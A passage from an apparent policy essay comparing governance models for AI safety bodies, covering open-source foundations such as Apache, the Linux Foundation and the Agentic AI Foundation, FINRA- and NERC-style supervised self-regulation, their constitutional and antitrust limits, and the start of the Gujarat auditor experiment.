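**Public money** would end the body's financial dependence on industry and spread the cost across everyone who benefits from safer AI. Thomas considers congressional funding too unstable and doubts that Congress would let civil servants earn $1 million. The CVE crisis supports the first objection. Britain's government-funded AI Security Institute has recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind on much lower pay, which weakens the second. Some experts will accept lower pay in return for public service and early access to new models, but it is unclear whether a body several times larger could find enough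 of them.

**Philanthropy** needs no legislation and can support work that neither companies nor governments want to fund. But many of the largest potential donors have ties to the industry. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly OpenAI stock, for instance, and Dustin Moskovitz, a major funder of AI safety research, was an early investor in Anthropic. A donor can also lose interest, and a body that expects to ask for another grant has reason not to upset the donor.

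A levy with a guaranteed minimum is the best long-term choice for a body that must sometimes fail companies' models, because those companies can neither withdraw the money nor easily shrink it. Philanthropy or advance payments from companies could cover the first few years if the payers get no power over staff or test results and their payments end on a fixed date. Without that date, Congress would have less reason to replace the payments with a levy.

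## Open-source foundations: separating money from technical control

An open-source foundation divides control, which limits what its funders can demand. Companies pay for the organization and may sit on its board, but the maintainers, the programmers who review changes to the software, decide which changes to accept.

Open-source software comes with a license that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code. A new project often has no legal existence. One volunteer registers the domain name, another pays for the server, and nobody can sign a contract for the group. A foundation takes over these assets, each of which gives its holder some power:

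| Asset | What the holder can do |
|---|---|
| Trademark | Decide whose software may use the project's name |
| Domain name, servers and accounts | Decide what people receive when they download or update the software |
| Money | Pay for security reviews, events and sometimes developers |
| Contracts and legal liability | Make agreements, and face lawsuits in place of individual volunteers |

A foundation can't make anyone donate, though. OpenSSL had one before Heartbleed and still had almost no money.

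### Apache and the Linux Foundation

The Apache Software Foundation grew out of a group of volunteers who maintained a popular web server, and it became a public charity in 1999. It gives positions of authority to individuals rather than to their employers. Someone who does useful work on a project can become a committer, with direct access to its code. Committers can later join the project's management committee, which votes on releases. Existing members of the foundation can also elect them as members. The members elect the board, which currently has nine people, every year.

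The Apache Software Foundation's board controls the money and trademarks but leaves technical decisions to each project's committee. A committee member who votes against a proposal must explain why in detail or suggest an alternative. Companies can sponsor the foundation, but sponsorship gives them no part in its governance.

The Linux Foundation is a trade association whose members are mostly companies. Softpedia reported that in early 2016 its Platinum members each paid $500,000 a year and together supplied ten directors, while Gold members supplied three and Silver members one. Individuals could join for $99. They could also elect their own directors until the foundation removed that right from its bylaws without announcing the change. Linux Pro Magazine's *Linux Foundation Eliminates Individual Membership* pointed out that this increased the power of the companies that provided most of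 the money.

Those directors don't run the software projects. A large project usually has one board for money and a separate committee for technical matters. At LF Edge (2021), which supports software for computing outside large data centers, each top-tier company appoints a director. The companies in the tier below elect one director for every ten of them, up to three. Under the charter of an LF Networking project, the technical committee seeks consensus, and if that fails, each voting member has one vote.

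Apache is better protected than the Linux Foundation against companies that want to buy influence, but a company can still gain some. Apache doesn't pay anyone to write software, so a company that wants a feature can assign ten engineers to it while independent volunteers work at weekends. The Linux Foundation raises far more money, hundreds of millions of dollars a year compared with a few million for Apache, probably because an executive can more easily justify a fee that comes with a board seat.

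### Leaving with the code

Anyone unhappy with how a foundation or company runs an open-source project can fork it, which means copying the code and developing it separately under a new name. The license permanently allows this, so a foundation or company that treats people badly can lose its developers and users.

The threat of a fork can work even against a company that owns the original software. In March 2024, the company behind Redis, a widely used database, replaced its open-source license with a more restrictive one. Within days, developers from companies including Amazon and Google forked the last open version, and the Linux Foundation began hosting the new project, Valkey. Redis offered an open-source license again in May 2025.

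Most groups can't fork a project so easily. A fork needs its own servers, security fixes and paid developers, and it has to persuade users to switch. It also loses the original name. In 2010 many of the developers of OpenOffice, a free alternative to Microsoft Office, left to start LibreOffice because they distrusted the software's new owner, Oracle. Oracle gave OpenOffice to Apache the next year. LibreOffice soon had far more active development, yet many people kept downloading OpenOffice because it was the name they knew.

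### WordPress

More than 40% of websites run on WordPress. Its co-founder Matt Mullenweg led the project and also ran Automattic, a company that sells WordPress hosting. He sat on the small board of the WordPress Foundation, which owned the trademark and had licensed its commercial use to Automattic. He also personally owned WordPress.org, the site from which most installations get updates and add-ons.

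In September 2024 Mullenweg publicly accused WP Engine, a rival hosting company backed by private equity, of profiting from WordPress while contributing very little to it, and of using the trademark in ways that confused customers. Automattic demanded 8% of WP Engine's revenue, payable in money or staff time. WP Engine called the demand extortion and said it used the name lawfully, as others in the industry did.

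Mullenweg then blocked WP Engine from WordPress.org, which cut its customers off from the usual updates. In October WordPress.org took over the listing for one of WP Engine's most popular add-ons and substituted its own version, citing security. WP Engine sued, and in December a federal judge in California ordered Mullenweg and Automattic to restore WP Engine's access and the listing while the case continued. In September 2025 the judge dismissed some of WP Engine's claims but let others proceed. Automattic countersued over the trademark the following month.

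Mullenweg had a fair complaint about companies that use shared software without supporting it, but he alone could decide what a competitor owed and punish it for not paying. WordPress had a foundation, but the foundation did not control the update server, the project's most powerful asset. The right to fork was little help to WP Engine, which already had the code and needed the server. In June 2025 a group of contributors announced FAIR, a Linux Foundation project to distribute updates without relying on WordPress.org.

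### Ruby Central and RubyGems

Programmers who use the Ruby language install shared code with two tools, RubyGems and Bundler. Ruby Central, a US non-profit, ran the public registry that supplies this code. It also paid some of the tools' maintainers, who controlled the source code through a shared account on the code-hosting site GitHub.

In September 2025 Ruby Central took control of that account and removed the maintainers' access. It said it was responsible for the registry's security and needed to limit administrative access to people with formal agreements. The concern was reasonable, because anyone who tampers with the tools can reach every company that installs code through them. Freedom Dumlao, a Ruby Central board member, wrote that the organization also risked losing funding if it didn't tighten its controls by a deadline.

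The maintainers answered that Ruby Central ran the registry but had never owned the tools. One of them, Ellen Dash, resigned and called the move a hostile takeover. The security argument looked weaker in October, when Ruby Central disclosed that it had failed to change its main cloud account's password, which a removed maintainer still knew.

That month Ruby's creator, Yukihiro Matsumoto, announced that the team that develops the language would take over the tools' repositories. Ruby Central kept the registry, and several former maintainers started a rival one, gem.coop.

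Both sides could claim to be the rightful steward because nobody had written down who owned the account. Dumlao's explanation also suggests that money can affect technical control even in a foundation meant to separate the two, because a funder doesn't need a vote on the code if the foundation can lock the maintainers out.

### Stewards in European law

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of software and connected devices, gives such organizations their own legal category, the open-source software steward. A steward is a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that provides sustained support for particular open-source software intended for commercial use and ensures that the software remains viable.

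Stewards must have a written cybersecurity policy and cooperate with the authorities. They must also report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting and serious security incidents, as far as their role involves them. The authorities can't fine a steward for breaking these rules. Manufacturers can face large fines and have much heavier duties, including assessing their products' risks, fixing flaws and demonstrating compliance before sale. Most of the law applies from December 2027.

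A company that builds open-source code into a product it sells is responsible for that product's security, whoever wrote the code. A law on AI agents could divide responsibility similarly, with light duties for the foundation that maintains a shared protocol and heavy ones for the company that sells the agent.

### The Agentic AI Foundation

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks by using other software. On December 9, 2025 the Linux Foundation announced a foundation for shared agent software, the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), or AAIF, with three projects:

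- Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect AI models to tools and data, which ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot already supported.
- Block, a payments company, contributed goose, a framework for building and running agents.
- OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a standard file that tells coding agents how to work on a particular software project.

The AAIF is a "directed fund", a pool of money within the Linux Foundation that has its own governing board. According to the Model Context Protocol team (2025), the board decides on the budget, recruits members and approves new projects, while each project controls its own technical direction. Anthropic gave up ownership of MCP, but the existing maintainers stayed in charge of its technical direction, led by Anthropic employee David Soria Parra.

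The annual dues below are those the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) lists for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation. The last column counts the members named at launch and those announced since, and its total is one fewer than the AAIF's own.

| Tier | Annual dues | Place on the governing board | Members by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | One seat each | 8, the maximum |
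| Gold | $200,000 | One shared, elected seat | 50 |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | None guaranteed | 195 |
| Associate (non-profits, universities and government) | Free | None, and no vote | 51 |

The Platinum members are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. At these prices, they pay a total of $2.8 million a year, while the Gold members pay $10 million and share a single seat. No company pays enough to threaten the budget by leaving, which is a strength. But a ninth company can't get equal standing at any price unless a Platinum member leaves or the AAIF changes its rules.

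According to *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026), the same eight companies also fill the technical committee, with one representative each. The committee sets the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals, and anyone can watch its meetings. It doesn't direct projects after they are admitted, so money is separate from technical control of MCP's code. The separation doesn't extend to admitting projects, because the highest fee comes with the right to sit on both bodies.

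David Nalley, who chairs the governing board, works at AWS and was previously president of Apache. He cited MCP Apps, an extension that lets tools display forms and charts inside a chat, as an early success. OpenAI and Anthropic developed it together and released it in January 2026. Nalley said that MCP's move to neutral governance made the collaboration possible. The move may have helped, but OpenAI had adopted MCP well before the AAIF existed, so the two companies already had reason to cooperate.

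Membership grew from 49 organizations at launch to 146 in February 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2026). The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026) reported 190 members in May, and its *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026) reported 247 in August. By October 22 the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) had 305 members and was hosting ten projects, including contributions from Hugging Face and Alibaba. Its newest Associate members, which can take part but can't vote, included the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's standards agency.

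Joining didn't automatically give these organizations much to do. In *A Stronger Voice*, a post on the AAIF's own site, Pineda (2026) admitted that members who wanted to contribute had often not known how to start.

### Does an open process spread power more widely?

One of the ten projects, Agent2Agent (A2A), lets an agent publish a description of what it can do so that other agents can send it tasks. Google launched A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported that A2A joined the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) in August 2026. The AAIF's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) argued that A2A's many competing backers would stay together only if none of them controlled it.

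Before that move, *Agentic Analysis for Agentic Infrastructure* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared A2A with ERC-8004, a proposed standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on the Ethereum blockchain. A2A had a steering committee of eight companies: Google, Microsoft, Cisco, AWS, Salesforce, SAP, IBM and ServiceNow. Maintainers accepted routine changes, and the committee decided disputed ones by majority vote. Only committee members cast binding votes. *Revisiting Sustainability by Design in AI Protocol Governance* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) later clarified that anyone could contribute or become a maintainer.

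ERC-8004 had no such committee. People discussed it on a public forum, and anyone could use it without approval. Its main registries went live in January 2026, and the proposal was still a draft in March.

Wang and Zhang collected 6,030 public comments, code changes and forum posts, and kept 4,323 after removing very short entries and those written by bots. A language model labeled each entry by its type of argument, its stance and its author's employer. They then linked people who had posted in the same discussion and used a Gini coefficient to measure how unequally the links were distributed. The coefficient is 0 if everyone has the same number of links and approaches 1 if a few people have nearly all of them.

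| | ERC-8004 | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Records analyzed | 142 | 4,181 |
| Gini coefficient of links | 0.804 | 0.779 |
| Share of links held by the three most connected people | 32.3% | 14.9% |
| Records mainly about trust and security | 34.5% | 4.0% |
| Records arguing about process | 13.9% | 25.4% |

Participation was about as unequal in one project as in the other. Wang and Zhang conclude that a small elite leads each project, and that the elite in the open process is harder to hold accountable because its authority rests on reputation rather than a formal position.

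They also attribute the difference in topics to governance. A simpler explanation is that the A2A records include bug reports and questions about working software, while most of the ERC-8004 records come from one forum thread about a proposal. Discussion of a company-led project at the same early stage might also have focused mostly on trust.

ERC-8004 also has few records, which is another weakness, so Wang and Zhang repeated the analysis with three more language models and 1,664 records from 34 related Ethereum standards. Inequality remained high, but the share of participants in the largest connected group rose from 33% to 92% for Ethereum and fell from 53% to 29% for A2A. They had reused the same A2A records, so the fall probably reflects how they processed the data. Wang and Zhang suggest that companies settle important matters in private, which leaves the public record fragmented, and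 that may still be true.

Counting posts also reveals little about who makes decisions, because a committee member who never comments on GitHub still has one of A2A's eight binding votes. The study is good evidence that opening a process to everyone doesn't lead to equal participation, but much weaker evidence that the two projects distribute power in the same way.

### Safety rules and the right to leave

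The right to fork, which protects people from a bad steward, also lets them avoid rules they dislike, even good ones. If MCP's maintainers required every agent to get a person's approval before spending money, a company that found this inconvenient could copy the code and delete the check. Open-source licenses deliberately give nobody the power to prevent this.

The need for compatibility wouldn't stop the company, since its agents could skip the approval step and still exchange messages with every other agent. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) examined five protocols, including MCP, A2A and ERC-8004, and found that none sets out when agents must refer a collective decision to a human. Maintainers could add such a requirement, but they couldn't stop others from removing it from their own copies.

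A foundation can refuse to let a non-compliant version use its trademark. The Linux Foundation's cloud computing arm does this with Kubernetes, software for managing large numbers of programs across many servers. A vendor can call its product "Certified Kubernetes" only if the product passes a shared set of tests. This works well when customers insist on the name, but it has no effect on a company that uses its own version privately or sells to customers who don't care about the name.

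An open-source foundation can tolerate such companies because when they leave, they mostly harm themselves. If a frontier developer leaves a safety body and releases a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, the harm falls on everyone else. The body therefore needs authority over companies that would rather leave, which a law can provide but a foundation's charter can't.

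## Self-regulation under a government supervisor

A supervised SRO has authority even over companies that would rather leave, because the law requires every firm in the trade to join. The SRO is funded by its members' fees and writes rules that have the force of law for them. A government agency can approve, change or cancel those rules. Without this oversight, companies would be making law for themselves and their competitors.

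### How FINRA came to cover every broker

In 1934 Congress created the SEC but left the stock exchanges to police their own members. The Maloney Act of 1938 extended this approach to brokers who traded outside the exchanges by letting them form an association and register it with the SEC. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered the following year.

Joining NASD was originally voluntary, but staying out was expensive because members could give each other discounts that they refused to outsiders. Congress made membership mandatory in 1983, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire*. In 2007 NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA, which now oversees about 3,200 firms and 630,000 people.

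FINRA's board has ten industry governors. Member firms elect seven of them, with three seats for small firms, one for mid-size firms and three for large ones. Public governors, who can't have material business ties to brokerage firms, must outnumber the industry governors. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) notes that the SEC requires a majority of the board to be independent.

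FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) reports operating revenue of $1.66 billion. Regulatory fees, which depend mainly on firms' income, trading and staff, brought in 60% of this. Charges for services such as qualification exams and advertising reviews brought in 23%, and contract work, mostly for exchanges, brought in the other 17%.

FINRA leaves fines out of its budget and sets no target for them, so that it can meet its budget without fining anyone, according to FINRA (2026). This is a sensible rule, but fines still save it money. FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* lists $84.9 million of 2025 spending that fines could pay for and $74.2 million in fines imposed that year, so FINRA had to find only the remaining $10.7 million elsewhere.

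### How FINRA makes a rule and punishes a firm

A substantial new rule goes through four steps:

1. FINRA's staff draft the rule, often with advice from committees of member firms, and the board approves it.
2. FINRA files the rule with the SEC, which publishes it for comment.
3. The SEC has 45 days to approve the rule, reject it or open a fuller review. With extensions, that review can last until 240 days after publication.
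4. The SEC must approve the rule if it is consistent with securities law. It can later add to, change or delete the text through its own rulemaking.

A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA files it, and the SEC then has 60 days to suspend it.

An enforcement case usually starts with an examination. In 2025 FINRA carried out 970 routine examinations and worked on more than 6,500 examinations or investigations that had a specific cause, such as a complaint. Firms must hand over the records FINRA asks for, and it can bar people who refuse to cooperate. Its enforcement staff can then drop the case, settle it or file a formal complaint.

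If the case doesn't settle, a panel decides it, usually a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry. The losing side can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, and a firm or broker that loses there can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal appeals court. For example, the Council fined the Utah brokerage Wilson-Davis $490,000, and the firm appealed to the SEC in August 2025, according to FINRA's *Disciplinary Actions October 2025* (2025).

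### FINRA's record

The figures below come from FINRA's *Key Statistics*. Disgorgement means giving up profits made by breaking the rules, and restitution means repaying customers.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New disciplinary actions | 808 | 782 | 743 | 610 | 730 |
| Fines and disgorgement (millions) | $60.7 | $97.9 | $64.4 | $103.2 | $75.6 |
| Restitution (millions) | $25.2 | $47.0 | $26.2 | $7.5 | $24.0 |
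| Firms expelled | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| People barred | 246 | 269 | 227 | 178 | 182 |

In 2025 FINRA expelled one firm, barred 187 people and ordered $17.1 million in restitution. InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026) reported that the law firm Eversheds Sutherland, which counts cases differently, found that the number of cases fell by 22% that year, to 431.

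These numbers show that FINRA uses its powers, including the power to end a career, but not whether it uses them enough. A fall in cases could mean that brokers are behaving better or that FINRA is looking less hard for misconduct. According to FINRA (2026), its board received a briefing in June on an external review of the enforcement program.

The documented failures are more informative. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz studied dealers on Nasdaq, a stock market that NASD then owned. Prices moved in eighths of a dollar, but the dealers almost never quoted an odd number of eighths for 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks. The dealers profited from the gap between their buying and selling prices, and avoiding odd eighths kept that gap at a quarter of a dollar or more. NASD was supposed to police them, and in 1996 the SEC censured it for failing to. Thomas notes that the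 scandal led the SEC to require more diverse boards, with seats for the public.

FINRA and NASD also examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without discovering his multibillion-dollar fraud. In 2009 a special committee of FINRA's board found that FINRA's examinations had weaknesses and that FINRA had missed warnings about another large fraud, run by Allen Stanford. The SEC had also missed or mishandled warnings about both men, so its supervision wasn't much of a second check.

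Other critics say FINRA is too gentle with large firms. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Brad Bennett, FINRA's former enforcement chief, has said some find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. Kahn also reports that FINRA labeled no firm "restricted" in the first year after it gained the power to apply that label to high-risk brokerages. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigators, identified at least 13 candidates from public information. Executives at small brokerages complain that FINRA targets them because they can't afford to fight back (*Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire*, InvestmentNews, 2026).

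### The reforms of 1975

William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC in the late 1930s, wanted the exchanges to take the lead in regulating themselves while the government kept a shotgun "behind the door" and hoped never to use it. This arrangement worked badly in the late 1960s, when brokers took on more trades than their clerks could process and many firms failed.

In 1975 Congress gave the SEC authority to approve or review a wider range of exchange rules and disciplinary decisions. It also gave the SEC more power to change those rules, issue its own and enforce the law directly. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls this shift the federalization of self-regulation.

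Cato argues that Congress therefore can't simply copy FINRA for AI. A private body that can keep a company out of the market needs close government supervision, for both policy and constitutional reasons. But supervision brings approvals, appeals and delays, which self-regulation was meant to avoid. Cato expects that a single body with every power would effectively become a federal regulator. Cato would instead have several specialized private bodies test models, each under an existing agency, and leave penalties and release bans to the government.

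The history supports Cato's claim that authority tends to move toward the agency, but it is weaker evidence that the result isn't worth having. Half a century after the reforms, FINRA still writes detailed rules and conducts thousands of examinations, and its minor rule changes take effect immediately. Splitting the work would also create delays, since a single AI model can pose both cyber and biological risks and might need approval from two bodies.

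### How electricity regulation differs

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the electric grid. These standards were still voluntary when a blackout in August 2003 cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Congress responded in 2005 with a law that made them compulsory in the United States, under the supervision of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC).

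FERC can approve a standard or send it back, but unlike the SEC, it can't rewrite the text. It must also give due weight to NERC's technical expertise. FERC can order NERC to propose a standard on a topic that lacks one.

After gunmen damaged a large substation near San Jose, California, in April 2013, FERC ordered NERC to propose a standard on physical security. The order, issued in March 2014, gave NERC 90 days. NERC met the deadline, and FERC approved the standard in November. FERC objected to the word "widespread", which it thought might exclude some important substations, but it could not remove the word itself and had to direct NERC to do so.

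This leaves technical drafting with engineers, but a body that opposes an order could send back a weak standard, and its members could vote down a strong one. NERC's rules let its board act if members do not approve a standard that FERC has ordered. The board first used this power in August 2024, for a standard on how solar and wind plants should respond to grid disturbances.

An AI statute could combine the two models by letting the agency order the private body to write a standard on a topic, and write a temporary one itself if the body missed the deadline. The agency would need enough technical staff to make that threat credible.

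### When private enforcement is constitutional

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress can't give government power to a private body unless a government agency controls how the body uses it. A company that challenges an SRO under this doctrine usually also argues that, if the SRO is really part of the government, its senior officials must be appointed in the way the Constitution requires for federal officers.

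Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage, made both arguments against FINRA. In 2022 a FINRA panel found that Alpine had misused customers' money and ordered it to stop and to repay more than $2.3 million. The next year FINRA started a fast-track case to expel the firm after concluding that it had violated the cease-and-desist order more than 35,000 times (AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*).

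In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., barred FINRA from expelling Alpine before the SEC could review the decision. All three judges agreed on this but split 2 to 1 on FINRA's wider authority, according to the law firm Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024). The dissenting judge would have stopped the whole fast-track case. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal, which left FINRA's structure intact for now (Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025)). FINRA changed its rules so that the SEC can review a fast-track expulsion before it takes effect.

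Alpine then lost its broader case in April 2026, when Judge Beryl Howell held that FINRA is a private body under sufficient SEC control. Howell ruled for FINRA on seven of eight claims and said Alpine would have to take the eighth, about jury trials, directly to an appeals court (Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026)). Alpine plans to appeal, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*.

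FINRA may have more difficulty with the right to a jury trial. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that defendants are entitled to a jury when the SEC seeks civil penalties for securities fraud. In March 2026 another appeals court considered a similar claim against FINRA by the chief executive of a brokerage's parent company, who had never registered with FINRA. The court rejected the claim because the executive had not raised it before the SEC, but suggested that the claim might otherwise have succeeded. According to Quinn Emanuel, one judge, Eric Murphy, questioned whether brokers have accepted FINRA's private hearings now that they have to join. Compulsory membership stops firms from leaving FINRA, but it also weakens the argument that they agreed to its hearings.

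Some critics want courts to go much further. *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026), by a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, an advocacy group, argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional because its officials who enforce federal law were not properly appointed. Judge Howell rejected a similar argument.

### The horse-racing cases

Congress copied much of FINRA's design in 2020, when it gave a private non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, power to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supervises the Authority.

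At first the FTC could reject one of the Authority's rules only if it conflicted with the law or with rules already in force. When people objected to limits on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it couldn't question the Authority's policy. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, found this arrangement unconstitutional in November 2022. Congress amended the law within weeks to let the FTC cancel, add to or modify the Authority's rules. All three appeals courts that considered the amended rulemaking system accepted it.

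They disagree about enforcement. In *National Horsemen's Benevolent & Protective Association v. Black*, decided on June 11, 2026, the Fifth Circuit held that the Authority can't investigate, search, fine and sue people without the FTC's permission. It compared the arrangement to a private car club stopping speeding drivers and issuing tickets that the police could review later. The court also described a veterinarian who left two buckets of a newly banned substance in a trailer. The Authority's investigators searched the trailer, and the veterinarian received a $5,000 fine and a 14-month ban, which the FTC declined to review.

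The Sixth Circuit upheld the same system in December 2025, reasoning that the FTC has the final say over both rules and enforcement (Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025)). The court thought the FTC could use its new rulemaking power to restrict searches or require better hearings. The Fifth Circuit replied that an agency can't use a rule to take over powers that Congress gave to someone else.

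The agencies' powers differ in ways that matter to this dispute:

| What the agency can do | SEC over FINRA | FERC over NERC | FTC over the horse-racing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject a proposed rule | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rewrite a rule | Yes | No, but it can order a new proposal | Yes, since the 2022 amendment |
| Overturn a penalty | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Investigate and penalize firms itself | Yes | Yes | No, as the Fifth Circuit reads the law |

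The SEC can also remove FINRA's board members for cause or withdraw FINRA's recognition, and the Fifth Circuit relied on these powers to distinguish the two systems. The court expressed no opinion on whether FINRA is constitutional.

The law remained in effect in most of the country in July because the Fifth Circuit had put its ruling on hold, according to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026). The Eighth Circuit was still reconsidering its earlier decision in the Authority's favor. Oklahoma and other states had asked the Supreme Court to review their loss in the Sixth Circuit, and the other side's response was due by August 28, according to the docket for *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026).

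In a separate suit by Churchill Downs, the company that owns the Kentucky Derby, a federal court in April 2026 rejected the Authority's method of basing fees partly on prize money. Churchill Downs then asked the FTC to review the Authority's governance and transparency (Tupikova (2026), in *Churchill Downs Asks the FTC to Investigate Horse Racing's Own Regulator*).

Legislators who want a private AI body to survive either outcome should give its supervisor all the powers the SEC has over FINRA, and delay serious penalties until the supervisor can review them. The electricity law already imposes a similar delay, since a NERC penalty can't take effect until at least 31 days after NERC notifies FERC. An emergency order to withdraw a dangerous model couldn't wait that long, so the supervising agency would need the power to issue one itself.

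### The president's control over the supervisor

The more control an agency has over a private body, the more it matters who controls the agency. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss FTC commissioners without showing neglect or misconduct. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent that had protected the independence of such commissions.

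The decision directly covers only the FTC. But dozens of agencies, including FERC, have similar protections that now look vulnerable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). On the same day, the Court upheld protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the Fed's distinct history, which a new AI agency would lack. Securities law never expressly protected SEC commissioners from dismissal, although courts had long assumed they were protected.

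If an AI body required a safety test that delayed a model the president wanted released, the president could dismiss commissioners who refused to cancel the rule and nominate others. Before repealing it, the replacements would usually have to publish their proposal, consider comments and give reasons that could withstand review in court, but they could stop enforcing the rule much sooner.

People who favor this control argue that voters can hold a president responsible but not an independent commissioner. That view is reasonable, but with this control in place, supporters of an AI SRO can't promise independence from politics just because a commission supervises it.

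Congress can still slow a president down. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of commissioners for any decision, or a supermajority that needs votes from both parties. These rules can also leave an agency unable to act. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had too few members to make major decisions for about six months in 2017, and an AI supervisor in that position couldn't approve new safety rules. The statute could avoid this with a default, such as automatic approval after a fixed period unless the agency objects, but that would weaken the government control that courts require.

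### What antitrust law allows

US antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A supervised SRO has some protection from this law because Congress has told it to regulate its members, but the protection depends on how closely the agency supervises the SRO's particular decision.

Government supervision mattered in two antitrust suits against the New York Stock Exchange. The exchange had ordered its members to cut their private wire connections to a Texas broker, without giving him a reason or a hearing. In 1963 the Supreme Court refused to shield the exchange from his suit, partly because the SEC had no power to review the order. In 1975 the Court shielded the exchange from a suit over its members' fixed commissions, because the SEC had authority over those rates and had actively reviewed them.

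Thomas argues that an AI SRO would similarly let rivals coordinate on safety without antitrust liability. That is plausible for rules an agency has approved, but much less certain for private understandings among companies about how to apply them. Congress could settle this by specifying in the law which decisions are protected.

Without such a law, antitrust is the main legal limit on AI self-regulation, according to *Governing AI Without Agencies*. The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Developing a test together and publishing the results is usually lawful. Agreeing not to release models that fail the test is riskier, because it restricts what customers can buy. An agreement to delay all new models for three months would be riskier still, even if every company sincerely wanted the time for safety work.

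Good intentions are a weak defense against an antitrust claim. An engineers' society once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that argument because antitrust law doesn't let an industry decide that competition itself is harmful. AI companies could more easily defend a narrow safety test than a general agreement to slow down, especially if outsiders helped write the test and any developer could take it on equal terms.

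Companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned agreement. A favorable answer reduces the risk of a government case, but it doesn't stop a competitor or customer from suing for triple damages.

Sharing information about threats is easier to protect from antitrust liability than jointly deciding on releases. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 created an antitrust exemption for companies that exchange information to prevent or investigate cyberattacks. The law lapsed briefly in autumn 2025 before Congress renewed it for a few months. Its exemption is limited to cybersecurity, so two developers comparing evidence that their models could help someone make a biological weapon would have to rely on ordinary antitrust law, which usually allows such exchanges if the companies keep prices and release plans out of them.

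## Certification: who checks compliance and who checks the checkers

FINRA's own staff examine its members, but most industries leave compliance checks to outside assessors. The companies being assessed usually choose and pay these assessors, so an assessor that finds a client noncompliant risks losing that client's fee the next year.

This can distort the results even if nobody offers a bribe. A company can look for an assessor with a reputation for leniency, and an assessor can win business by charging less and doing less work. Assessors also have some reason to be strict, because a certificate is worth little once buyers and regulators stop trusting the assessor that issued it. Economists had studied this conflict mostly in theory until an experiment in India measured it.

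### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator.

The system had good safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed technical degrees and a government certificate, which they had to renew every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed inaccurate reports. Yet plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees. At that price, some auditors probably didn't take all the measurements.

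Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. Their sample was all 473 plants subject to this kind of audit in two industrial regions. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
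- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of payment from the plant.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The results for particulates (soot and dust) and for all pollutants together were:

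| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
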